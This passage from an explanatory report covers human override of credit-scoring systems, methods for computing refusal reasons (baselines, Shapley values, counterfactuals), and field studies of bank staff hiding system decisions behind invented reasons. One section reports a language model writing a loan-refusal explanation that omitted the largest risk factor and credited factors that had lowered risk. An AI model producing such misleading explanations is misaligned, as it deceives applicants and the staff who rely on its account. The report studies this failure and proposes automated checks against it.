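The effect on the quality of lending is less certain. Defaults did not differ clearly between the three procedures, but by the third month committees were reaching decisions as often without a score as with one, probably because they had learned to guess it. When Paravisini and Schoar compared the eight branches with eight similar ones, the default rate was 1.2 percentage points lower in the branches with scores (the usual rate was about 9.5%), but the statistical evidence for that difference is fairly weak.

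BancaMia's committees refused only 0.3% of the applications they decided, because they preferred to reduce the loan amount. The researchers could also follow loans that the regional manager approved later, so hardly any outcomes are missing for these applications. The main screening happened earlier, when loan officers in the field chose whom to bring to the committee, and the bank discarded its information about everyone else.

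### Adjustments that an algorithm can predict

Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, found that software can often predict managers' decisions from the information on file. This should not be possible if employees mainly contribute facts that are not in the file. The study covered 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large American bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard rated each customer from 1, the safest, to 15, and a manager could then change the rating. Managers often did, more often towards higher risk than lower. Machine-learning models reproduced the managers' final ratings with over 95% accuracy. The models relied mostly on the customers' financial figures and less on softer information, such as how well the firm was run.

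This suggests that the managers were largely following a rule that nobody had written down. The bank could add a good rule to the scorecard and apply it to every customer, but it would also want to know if the rule was a shared prejudice. Harding and Vasconcelos cannot say which it was, because they did not study repayment. They left it out because only 359 customers' loans had gone into default and the bank often renegotiated troubled loans.

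The 95% may also overstate how replaceable the managers were. Each customer appears in the data more than eight times on average, and a rating that seldom changes is easy to predict. Someone at the bank also had to judge how well a firm was run before an algorithm could use that judgement. But some of the variation in adjustments depended on which manager handled the file, and a customer would be unlikely to see that as expertise.

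Liu's *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* suggests that models are better at weighing figures, while staff are needed to find out what lies behind them. The study examined more than 30,000 loans made by a Chinese small-business lender between 2011 and 2015, and found that a machine-learning model handled the figures much better than loan officers did. The officers used only a few of the useful figures and concentrated on striking ones, such as a sudden jump in cash flow. But they used these to decide what to ask about, and someone still has to ring the customer to find out what caused the jump.

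### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026, first circulated in 2025) that referring only the unclear cases to staff, as the German banks do with yellow results, can worsen discrimination. They are mainly concerned with systems that withhold their prediction when it is uncertain, so that the employee decides unaided.

Their argument starts from the fact that predictions tend to be less certain for groups with little credit history or few examples in the training data. A rule that sends uncertain cases to staff will therefore send a larger share of applications from these groups, even though the rule doesn't mention any group. Their applications take longer, and the result depends more on which employee handles them. The employee cannot predict the outcome any better than the model can, and has to decide without even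 the model's rough estimate.

Referring one group to staff more often than another can harm or help that group, depending on how accurate the staff are. Suppose that two groups each contain 1,000 people who would repay, and that the lender refers 10% of group A and 25% of group B. If the system would wrongly refuse 20% of the referred applicants and staff wrongly refuse 30%, group A loses 10 loans through referral and group B loses 25. If staff wrongly refuse only 10%, group A gains 10 loans and group B gains 25. In both cases, most of the applicants delayed by referral are in group B.

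Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the employee every prediction and put a yellow flag on the uncertain ones, so that everyone goes through the same process and no information is lost. They admit that the flag could backfire. They worry most that a lender will see the flag and refuse an applicant whom the system rated as safe, but with low confidence. How often this happens is unknown, since the paper is a legal analysis of hypothetical cases and contains no new lending data. They also say that most overrides by lenders are no better than chance or favour people who are already advantaged, but the study they cite for this, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, is about bail judges.

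The choice of which cases count as uncertain needs some care as well. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, a standard measure:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability of default. The entropy H is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. But at the bank in the example above, an applicant with a 50% chance of default is an easy refusal. The close calls are applicants near the break-even rate of 13%, whose entropy is below 0.6. A lender that referred the applications with the highest entropy would therefore send its underwriters mostly easy refusals.

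Cases near the cut-off can be uncertain for two reasons. The system may have ten years of records that show a borderline risk, in which case an underwriter with the same records has little to add. Or it may have almost no records, and then a payslip, a reference or a phone call could change the answer. Costello and colleagues found that extra discretion helped most with the firms that were hardest to learn about from public sources. Jansen and colleagues found the opposite for complex car loans, where underwriters did worse than the system. The most likely explanation is that the suppliers in the first study knew their customers, while the car lender's underwriters mostly knew only what was in the file. Referring applicants with few records makes sense if the underwriter has the time and the means to find out more.

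### Where discretion has helped

Even well-informed staff make better decisions if they rarely override the system. For *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu ran a field experiment with loan evaluators who worked alongside an accurate algorithm. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's errors. Evaluators who disagreed too much made decisions worse.

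Useful disagreements with the system tended to start when an evaluator noticed an inconsistency. Some evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation, and sometimes those factors conflicted with each other or with the case. These evaluators did not override much more often than the others, but they chose better cases to override, turning away fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu gave no figures in the interview and did not explain how the researchers knew which refused applicants would have repaid. Green, however, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations. An explanation may help when employees can check it against the file, and do harm when it merely sounds convincing.

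People also differ in how well they override. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. Nobody has established that loan officers divide in the same way. If they do, a bank should grant the authority to override to particular people rather than to everyone with a certain job title, and it would need to see many overrides from each person to identify them. The Chinese lender could do this within a year, because its officers approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, most of them against the system's advice. A branch employee who overrides one refusal a month would not make enough overrides in a whole career.

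The case for discretion is therefore strongest where employees can learn something the data lack, have a specific reason for each override, and are paid for loans that get repaid, not just for loans made. Staff also need enough time, since the officers in Zhejiang did worse when they were tired or dealing with complicated files. Business lending meets these conditions more often than consumer lending, because there is more to ask a restaurant owner than someone buying a used car. For a small personal loan, half an hour of an officer's time may cost more than the better decision is worth.

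## How does a lender compute the reasons for a refusal?

A lender often has to explain a refusal, whether a system or an employee made the decision. US lenders must state the principal reasons, meaning the main factors behind the refusal. When a score decided the outcome, software can identify those factors by arithmetic, without anyone reading the file.

If an applicant fails a policy rule, such as one against lending to people in bankruptcy, that rule is the reason for the refusal and the lender has nothing to compute. A refusal based on a score is harder to explain because every factor contributes to the score. The lender cannot tell from the points alone which factor caused the applicant who scored 235 to miss the cut-off of 250. It has to compare the applicant's points with a baseline set.

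### Two baselines, two first reasons

The lender could compare the applicant with people who barely passed, or with everyone who applied. This table does both, using invented averages:

| Factor | This applicant | Average, barely passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of existing credit limits | 45 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
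| Recent payment record | 130 | 120 | −10 | 110 | −20 |
| Total | 235 | 255 | 20 | 240 | 5 |

The applicant lost the most points on use of credit limits when compared with people who barely passed, but on length of credit history when compared with all applicants. The average for length of history is higher among all applicants because people with very long histories mostly pass easily, so they are rarely among those who barely passed.

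Both reasons are correct. The applicant would have scored 255 and passed with either 65 points instead of 45 for use of credit limits, or 80 points instead of 60 for length of history. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, accepts both baselines in its official commentary on Regulation B, the rule on giving reasons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results.

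One refusal can therefore have two correct first reasons, and two lenders could lawfully give the same applicant different ideas about what to do. The applicant might start paying off credit cards after reading one notice, but conclude from the other that only time can help. If both notices list both factors, only the order differs. But the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant, and on a scorecard with fifteen factors the baseline can determine which four appear.

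*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a baseline close to the cut-off, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it. The table supports this argument. The averages for all applicants add up to 240, which is below the cut-off, so the lender would refuse someone who matched every average but would have no shortfall from that baseline to report.

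Some other comparisons would be hard to defend. A lender that measured each factor against the maximum points would find shortfalls of 75, 30 and 20. It might then list recent payment record as the third reason, even though this applicant's payment record is better than the average of either group.

The calculation also depends on who made the decision. If the system refers the file to an underwriter who then refuses the loan, the CFPB requires reasons from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. If the score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons can come only from factors in the score.

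### Shapley values

A machine-learning model has no fixed points to compare, but a lender can take the difference in predicted risk between the refused applicant and a baseline applicant and divide it among the factors. The usual tool for this is the Shapley value. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) traces it to game theory, where it was used to divide revenue among people who had earned it together.

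The software starts with the baseline applicant and swaps in the refused applicant's values one factor at a time, noting how much the predicted risk changes at each step. A factor's effect depends on what the software has already swapped, so it goes through every possible order and averages the results:

contribution of factor j = sum over every set S without j of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

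Here n is the number of factors, S is a set of factors already swapped, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the predicted risk after those swaps. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j.

With two factors, the sum is short enough to do by hand. Suppose a model predicts these probabilities of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%:

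| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Light card use | 4% | 5% |
| Heavy card use | 6% | 15% |

The baseline applicant has light card use, a long history and a risk of 4%. The refused applicant has heavy card use, a short history and a risk of 15%. The method changes the baseline applicant's values to the refused applicant's one at a time, in both orders. Changing card use first adds 2 percentage points, and changing history then adds 9. Changing history first adds 1 point, and changing card use then adds 10. On average, card use contributes 6 points and history 5, which add up to the difference of 11. Most of that difference comes from the combination of heavy card use and a short history, and the method splits this combined effect equally between the two.

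*Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) sets out a theorem that explains much of the method's appeal. Among explanations that add up one contribution per factor, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions sum to the whole difference, a missing factor contributes nothing, and a factor's contribution does not fall when the model changes to rely on it more. On an ordinary scorecard, where the order of swapping does not affect the result, Shapley values are the shortfalls in the first table.

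The theorem does not determine which baseline the lender should use. In the two-factor example, someone with heavy card use and a long history would also get the loan, at a risk of 6%. If the lender makes that person the baseline, the applicant differs only in length of history, which then contributes all 9 points and replaces card use as the first reason.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of comparison applicants changes the leading factor in a refusal. They simulated credit records, trained a model that combines many decision trees, and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed. They first chose the 50 at random, then chose the 50 whom the model's trees sorted most like the refused applicant. The leading factor changed for 32% of refused applicants. When they kept the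 same comparison applicants but used different tree-building software, it stayed the same for at least 94%.

One simulated applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. People chosen at random from those who had just passed were also using 53% of their limits on average, so compared with them, card use was no disadvantage and late payments accounted for the refusal. The more similar group had all paid late at some point but were using only 27% of their limits. Compared with that group, card debt counted for almost twice as much as late payments. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change between the two comparisons was unusually large.

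The calculation also grows quickly with the number of factors. Six groups of factors require 64 predictions for each baseline applicant, and thirty separate factors would require more than a billion. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of the swaps or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

### Factors that work together or overlap

Splitting a combined effect equally between factors can keep the most useful reason out of a refusal notice. Shanklin and colleagues examined a method proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The method groups related data into factors that a customer could understand, calculates each factor's Shapley value against an approved baseline, and reports the factors with the largest values.

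In their example, heavy card use and a short credit history together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally between card use and history, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. But correcting either card use or history would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the bureau had recorded the card balance wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

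A lender could instead rank each factor by how much the risk would fall if only that factor changed. This works in the example but fails when an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger the same penalty. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want lenders to justify their choice of rule by the purpose of the notice, such as helping applicants find errors, and don't propose a replacement rule themselves.

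Overlapping data cause a similar problem. Suppose two fields record the same missed payment, the model adds 4 if either of them shows it, and heavy card use adds 3. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the two fields, so card use becomes the first reason even though the missed payment added more. A lender can avoid this by grouping the two fields before calculating. Sudjianto and Burakov did this with card balance, credit limit and the percentage of the limit used, partly because swapping just one of them can create an impossible customer, such as someone with no balance who is using half the limit. However, a large contribution from the group does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

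Another approach is to fill in a missing factor with the values that usually accompany the rest of the file. This avoids combinations of values that no real customer would have, but it can assign a contribution to a factor just because that factor tends to occur with others. When Sudjianto and Burakov removed instalment debt from their simulated formula for default, its average contribution among refused applicants, calculated this way, fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because people with a lot of instalment debt also tended to have other signs of financial stress. Such a figure gives some information about the applicant's risk, but a lender could not report the factor as a reason for refusal, because US rules restrict the reasons to factors the system actually scored.

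A correct calculation can still leave out an important cause if another factor already reflects it. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a combination of models on 32,581 loan applications. One input was a loan grade from A to G, which they describe as reflecting interest rate and credit history. In a simple logistic regression, a previous default was one of the strongest signs of risk. In the combined model, it ranked sixteenth of seventeen factors because the model relied on the grade instead. A refusal notice based on that ranking would correctly give the grade as a reason but would not mention the previous default that contributed to it.

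### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the applicant's data would have altered the decision. The applicant with 235 points needs 15 more. Suppose that using 40% of the credit limits instead of 85% would add 20 points. The lender could then write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had been using 40% of those limits. The statement is exact, and the lender can give it without revealing the rest of the scorecard.

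The idea became popular with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which recommends looking for the smallest change that gives a different result. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, set out the search as a formula. In words, the software looks for the altered file c that minimises this sum:

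(gap between the model's answer for c and the answer wanted) + (distance between c and the real file)

To measure distance, the software has to compare a percentage of a credit limit with years of history. A common solution is to divide each change by how much applicants typically differ from the median. Suppose the typical difference is 25 percentage points for card use and 6 years for history, and that five more years of history would also earn at least 15 points. Reducing card use by 45 percentage points is then a distance of 1.8, and adding five years of history is a distance of 0.8. The software would recommend the longer history, even though the applicant would have to wait until 2031 for it and might be able to pay off a card this month.

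Most refusals have several counterfactuals. This applicant could gain up to 20 points for payment record, so a perfect record would also have been enough. Neither baseline in the first table would produce that reason, because the applicant's payment record was better than both averages. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, explain that the two kinds of reason have different purposes. Principal reasons justify the decision by identifying what counted most against the applicant, while counterfactuals offer advice on how to pass. The easiest way to pass may have little to do with the applicant's worst problem.

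A counterfactual is useful as advice only under assumptions that lenders rarely check. One is that the applicant can make the change. Singh and colleagues give the example of telling people they would have got the loan if they had not defaulted in the past five years, which they cannot undo. Researchers can exclude such factors from the search, but there are many factors, including income, that only some applicants can change.

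The change also has to leave the other factors unchanged. If the applicant pays off a card and closes what was their oldest account, they might gain 20 points for card use but lose 10 for length of history. The new total of 245 would still be too low. Barocas and colleagues discuss someone who needs a higher income and whose lender also scores time in the current job. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets time in the job to zero, so the applicant may be refused again. Waiting for a raise improves both, so a smaller raise than the lender stated would be enough.

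Finally, the model and the cut-off have to stay the same until the applicant returns. If the lender raises the cut-off to 260 before then, an applicant who followed the advice and now has 255 points will be refused again. The lender's statement was true on the day of the first refusal, but many applicants will read it as a promise, which lenders cannot safely make if they retrain their models or adjust for the economy.

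Counterfactuals can also expose a badly built model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes a credit model that refused an applicant but would have approved the same person for a loan larger by 38. The explanation was accurate, but no sensible lender would give it to a customer. The researchers found this case by searching all the refused applicants for the smallest such change, so it doesn't show how common these results are. It supports the scorecard-building practice of requiring risk to move in only one direction as an input rises, which prevents most of them.

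A refusal usually has several true explanations, so the lender also has some power in choosing which to give. Barocas and colleagues worry that a lender could choose the one that serves its own interests rather than the customer's. Giving customers many explanations would reduce that power, but with enough explanations someone could reconstruct the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

### How a number becomes a sentence

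The results of these calculations are numbers attached to fields in a database, and the customer needs words. Many lenders assign each factor a reason code, a short label that stands for a standard wording. For the example applicant, with invented codes and the baseline of people who barely passed, the steps would look like this:

| Data in the system | Shortfall | Reason code | Wording in the notice |
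|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances ÷ credit limits | 20 points | R04 | Use of existing credit limits |
| Months since first account opened | 10 points | R11 | Length of credit history |

The customer sees only the last column. The notice leaves out the baseline the lender used, how far the applicant was from passing, and the fact that the first shortfall was twice the second. It may also leave out whether a factor was too high or too low. The CFPB lets a lender write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence", because the rules do not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

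Customers can usually guess whether a listed factor was too high or too low, but not always. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the applicant with the overdue account had a credit file more than 24 years old, and its age was the second-largest factor against that applicant compared with people who had just passed. The researchers had built in a pattern in which heavy card use is less worrying in a new file than in an old one. A customer who read "length of credit history" on the notice would naturally think that 24 years was too short, or that the bureau had lost some records.

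Reasons also lose meaning when one code covers several factors. If a lender uses "unstable financial situation" for a recent job change, irregular deposits and several new credit applications, an applicant cannot tell which of the three the system found. Someone who has worked for the same employer for ten years might never discover that the lender's records show a new job, whereas the wording "length of employment" would have pointed to the mistake. A vague phrase is also hard to prove wrong, which benefits the lender.

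How the lender prepares the data can also affect the wording. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* reports that just sorting a number into ranges, such as age bands, can make a factor appear more or less important. The paper treats this as a way to manipulate explanations, since a lender could use it to move an embarrassing factor down the list.

Developers have started to use language models instead of standard wordings. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the main factors behind each prediction, with the size and direction of their effects, and instructed it to describe only these. In one case they checked closely, a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the scoring model put the risk of default at 94%. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the generated text did not mention it. The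 text attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, although all three had slightly lowered the predicted risk and age was not among the main factors given to the language model.

One case cannot show how often this happens, and the language model was far weaker than those a lender could use in late 2026. But the text was fluent, and an employee without the underlying numbers would have had no reason to doubt it. Pratama and Tseng recommend a cheap remedy that works with any language model. Software compares each factor and direction in the text with the calculated ones, checks that the largest factor appears, and uses standard wording if either check fails.

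### Do different methods give the same reasons?

If several independent methods picked the same factors, a lender could be more confident in them. Researchers often compare Shapley values with LIME, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's file, scores each one with the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores. The weights serve as the factors' contributions.

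On Pratama and Tseng's loan data, LIME and Shapley values shared eight of their ten most important factors but only one of their top three. LIME ranked owning a home outright first, while Shapley values ranked it eleventh. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found less overlap on German Credit, a standard test set of 1,000 loan applicants. There, LIME shared six of its top ten factors with several versions of the Shapley method, which all agreed on the top ten.

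These rankings are averages over many applicants, so they don't show how often one person would get different reasons. They probably understate the problem for individuals, because averaging hides differences in direction. In Pratama and Tseng's model, income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants they examined and lowered it for the rest. This can be legitimate, since the same income may be plenty for a small loan and too little for a large one, but it means a lender can't explain an individual refusal with a general statement about how the model uses income.

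Counterfactual methods also give different results. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) took a refused applicant from the German Credit data and used three programs to find changes that would lead to approval. In two of the results, the applicant's checking account contributed most to the improvement; in the third, another factor did. For each set of changes, different ways of dividing up combined effects altered only the lower ranks, so the choice of comparison mattered more than the calculation that followed, as it did with baselines.

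Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are right, because methods that alter the same inputs may share the same mistakes. In another analysis of German Credit, *XALIGN* (2026) found values for which LIME and two versions of the Shapley method agreed on the direction of the effect, while simple if-then rules extracted to describe the same predictions gave the opposite direction.

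### Testing whether a reason is true

A better check is whether the reasons accurately reflect the model's behaviour in that case, which researchers call faithfulness. One test replaces the listed factors with baseline values and measures how much the predicted risk falls. Another keeps the listed factors, replaces all the others, and measures how much of the risk remains. If the reasons are faithful, the risk should fall substantially in the first test and mostly remain in the second.

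Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. The example of the missed payment recorded in two fields shows how. The model adds 4 if either field shows the missed payment and 3 for heavy card use, which makes 7 in total. Suppose the notice has room for one reason, and the lender hasn't grouped the two fields:

| Reason given | Risk removed by replacing it | Risk left when it alone remains |
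|---|---|---|
| First record of the missed payment | 0 | 4 |
| Heavy card use | 3 | 3 |

The first test ranks card use higher, because the missed payment is recorded twice and replacing one record changes nothing while the other is still there. The second test ranks the missed payment higher, because it is enough to produce most of the risk by itself. The results differ, though neither test is wrong, because the first measures what the refusal depended on and the second measures what was sufficient to cause it.

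Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single test is right for every purpose and that the choice has to be justified by the setting. For a notice to a refused applicant, they think a baseline near the cut-off is clearly better, but that the setting doesn't determine how to treat combined effects. Their argument is persuasive but theoretical, and they did not measure how often the tests conflict on a bank's real refusals.

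A reason can also be faithful to the model but wrong about the applicant. In their simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov knew the formula that determined who would default, so they could compare the model's reasons with those from the formula. When both used the same baselines, the leading factor matched for 93.2% of refused applicants. For the other 6.8%, a notice could accurately report the model's leading factor and still give the wrong main reason. The researchers had 100,000 simulated records to train on and a model that fitted them well. A lender with messier data should expect more mismatches, and it has no true formula to check against.

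A lender can at least test its notices against its own system by changing the listed factors and running the application again. The test is meaningful only if the lender chooses the baseline, the groups of factors and the measure of success beforehand, because a lender that chose them after seeing the results would nearly always find a test that its notices pass.

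## Why can staff often not explain a refusal, and what do they say instead?

A lender's software can produce accurate reasons for a refusal that the employee who has to pass them on cannot understand. At a large German bank, the system refused a customer with an above-average income and no debts. The stated reason was an "unstable financial situation", and the loan consultant did not understand what that meant.

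A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how it reached its output, so opacity depends on the person as well as the system. An analyst who built a scorecard can account for every point on it, while a loan officer who uses the same scorecard may see only a red light. Several things can keep the loan officer from knowing more, and removing one often leaves the others.

### What keeps staff from knowing

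Secrecy was enough to keep the consultants at Main Finance from knowing CleverLoan's rules. The rules were verifiable, and the supplier's chief executive told Strich and colleagues that each decision was based on a scorecard approved by management. But only a few people at the supplier knew what the rules were. A more readable model would not have helped the consultants, because nobody would have shown it to them. The supplier may have had good reasons for this, since competitors could copy a scorecard, and consultants who were already altering entries to get round the system would have found that much easier if they had seen how it awarded points.

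Even when a lender hides nothing from its staff, its model may be too complex for them to explain. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees has no table of points for staff to consult. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), an interview study, found that data scientists have tools for examining such models, but that the results often make no sense to the business staff who have to act on them. One credit model in the study used app logins and cash machine visits. It also treated having a personal loan but no credit card as a negative predictor, which the researchers call counter-intuitive. A loan officer could tell a customer about that factor without being able to explain why it mattered.

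CleverLoan's interest rates and lending criteria also change as new repayment records come in, so a consultant who has worked out a rule from experience may not notice when it no longer applies. This kind of knowledge is uncertain. For example, Strich and colleagues describe a rule that applicants must have lived in Germany for at least six months, but one consultant told them that the system refused people who had been there for less than a year. The consultant may have been speaking loosely or have guessed the rule wrongly from a handful of refusals, or the rule may have changed.

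A reason can also clash with what consultants have learned on the job. Experienced consultants looked for signs such as monthly spending that varied a lot or an account that was sometimes overdrawn. The system uses patterns in the records of many past customers, and some of these patterns contradict a consultant's experience. Even with a full and correct explanation, a refusal might then look like a mistake. Sometimes it will be one, and a consultant who cannot see the rules has no way to tell.

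Finally, the employee usually sees only a summary. When the German bank's system refuses a loan, it produces a single page of bullet points that approximate the reasons. Short summaries are easy to misread, especially if staff also have a general idea of how the model works. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight overall, although credit history may have decided a particular case. A loan officer who remembers from training that income matters most could easily give the wrong reason.

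### What consultants said instead

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists "a sentence a loan officer composes after the fact" among the ways a bank with a complex model can come up with a reason for a refusal. The best evidence on such sentences comes from *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025), which compares three workplaces where software had taken over a decision from experienced staff who still had to present it to other people. The workplaces were the German bank, a company that develops new plant varieties, and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. Each researcher had been studying one of them separately, and they noticed the similarity when they discussed their cases.

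The fieldwork at the bank ran from January 2019 to January 2025. It included about 31 days of observation, a review of company documents, and interviews and informal conversations with 55 loan consultants and 15 customers. The bank is almost certainly Main Finance, because both have the same number of employees and automated their loan decisions in the same year, and Mayer worked on both studies. The studies may share some interviews, so it is best to treat them as evidence about one bank.

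Before the system arrived, consultants explained their own decisions. They adapted the explanation to the customer, using a chart for one person and a calculation for another. One consultant used to tell people who could not afford a loan that a refusal was best for them, because they would otherwise end up in a spiral of debt. Customers might not have liked this explanation, but they could check it against their own bank statements.

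After the system took over the decisions, the bank intended consultants to explain refusals using the one-page summary, but they often kept the screen turned away from the customer and gave their own reasons. Mayer and colleagues call this masking, where staff explain the system's decision in their own professional terms and withhold its stated reasons from the customer.

Masking can be harmless, as when a consultant reads that a customer's existing debts are too high and explains this in everyday language. The customer doesn't see the page but still learns the reason. Masking becomes a problem when the consultant doesn't understand or believe the summary. For instance, if the summary gave low income as the reason but the consultant considered the customer's income above average, the consultant might blame a negative credit history or a new income threshold, because these were common causes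 of refusal. One consultant found it "quite convenient" to say that inflation or the currency market had led to new thresholds, since the customer had no way of knowing whether this was true. The consultant could then add, much as in the old explanation, that the threshold was there to protect the customer from too much debt, even though it might not exist.

Mayer and colleagues show that masking was an established practice at this bank and explain why consultants did it. They did not count how often consultants masked a decision or how often the reason they gave was false, which would have required comparing what consultants told customers with the summary on the screen over many refusals. The study therefore can't show what share of refused customers were misled.

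### Why they hid the summary

Consultants were afraid of becoming unnecessary, which was reasonable because the bank had already moved receptionists into the job after a short course. Customers came to the branch because they regarded the consultant as the expert. A consultant who turned the screen round and read out bullet points would have shown them that they could have applied online. One consultant worried about "rationalizing myself out of the equation". Another said that staff were increasingly dependent on technology but did not want to admit it to customers.

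The bank had also made its consultants responsible for explaining decisions without giving them the rules or any way to change the result. Reading out "unstable financial situation" to someone with a steady job and no debts might seem insulting, and the consultant would be unable to answer the customer's next question. Consultants had always explained refusals in their own words, and continuing to do so must have felt more natural than reading from a page they did not trust.

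These reasons explain why the consultant did not want to read out the summary, and they are understandable, but they do not justify making up a threshold. The consultant could have admitted to not knowing what the stated reason meant. However, an employee who fears for their job has little incentive to admit this to a customer, and the bank did not provide one.

Newcomers to the job seem to have behaved differently, since those Strich and colleagues interviewed earlier were happy to show customers the refusal. They had no reputation for judging loans, so they had less to lose by admitting that the system had made the decision. Mayer and colleagues do not report results for new and experienced consultants separately, so it is unclear whether the newcomers later started masking.

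An experienced consultant claimed in those earlier interviews that the newcomers could not explain a refusal because they did not know what the system evaluated. The experienced consultants had no access to the rules either. They could offer plausible reasons because they had made loan decisions for years, and it may have been hard to tell these reasons apart from knowledge of the particular case.

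### Customers who did not argue

Customers often found the explanations generic and hard to reconcile with their own finances. In one meeting researchers observed, a consultant looked at the screen and told a customer that the bank had refused his loan because of a problem in his credit history. The customer was surprised because he had no outstanding debts. When the consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry the customer didn't know about, he paused and said, "Mhm, okay, weird."

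Mayer and colleagues do not report what reason the summary gave in this case, so the consultant may have been right. The customer left without knowing whether he needed to get his file from the credit bureau and look for the entry, or whether the consultant was guessing and there was no entry to find.

Few customers pushed back, because they thought they lacked the knowledge to challenge an expert. One said, "Okay, if you say so; I guess you know best." Another supposed they might just not understand, and talked of trying a competitor. When a confused customer left politely, it could be hard for the consultant to tell that they weren't satisfied. The consultant would also rarely learn later what had been wrong with the explanation, since most people apply for a loan at this bank only once or a few times over several years.

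By the final visit in 2025, the bank's managers had become worried about consultants masking the system's role, though they were worried for the business rather than about whether customers were hearing the truth. Consultants had done this to prove that they were still needed, but the managers saw signs that it was having the opposite effect. The bank's main advantage over its online rivals was personal advice, and consultants now offered little of value in making or explaining a decision. One manager feared that customers would feel the technology did everything and go straight to a digital bank.

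### Seed sorters and recruiters

At the plant company, seed sorters also began by masking, but later learned to give better explanations. They had judged seeds by eye and hand for decades. From 2017 the company developed machines that used X-rays and other images to separate good seeds from bad, and the sorters' job shrank to loading and running them. They still had to explain the results to supply chain managers, who decide which seeds go to which buyer. At first, sorters blamed the colour or size of the seeds, even when they knew the machine might have sorted them on some other basis.

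The supply chain managers found this too vague. They needed to know what was wrong with a batch to choose which country to send it to, and one complained in a team meeting that sorters sometimes just said a batch was bad because of its colour. The sorters began to study the machine's images and noticed features that seemed to go with slow or uneven growth. They showed these to the managers, asked where each batch was going, and eventually met them every week. Some sorters ran small research projects comparing the images' features with how the seeds did in the field.

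Recruiters never hid the software's role, because the senior managers they worked for already had a low opinion of their judgement. When software began to choose job candidates, recruiters were glad to present its personality scores as objective facts. One admitted having no idea why the software had picked out particular traits. Managers were impressed until they started asking questions, such as whether a score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters then spent four months working with the developers on a new report that compared candidates with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions.

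| | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needed the explanation | Customers, often met only once | Supply chain managers, met regularly | Senior managers, met regularly |
| Did these people value the staff's expertise? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| What staff did at first | Hid the system's output | Hid the system's output | Showed the output |
| What staff did later | Went on hiding it | Studied the output and added their own knowledge | Had the output redesigned |

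Mayer and colleagues conclude that repeated contact made the difference. Seed sorters and recruiters kept hearing from the same people that their explanations were not good enough, while loan consultants did not. This is convincing as a partial explanation, but a comparison of three workplaces cannot rule out other causes. Sorters could watch the machine at work and see an image of what it had judged, whereas loan consultants had one page of bullet points. Sorters could also find out how the seeds grew, but loan consultants never learn whether a refused customer would have repaid. Even if they had met the same customers every week, they would have had much less to learn from.

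The study also judges explanations by whether people understood and accepted them, not by whether they were true. A sorter who pointed to part of an image and predicted late growth was giving useful advice about the seed, but the machine might have rejected it for another reason. Supply chain managers sometimes used sorters' explanations to reject buyers' complaints and refuse refunds. A buyer in that position would want to know whether the explanation was correct.

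### What a false reason costs the customer

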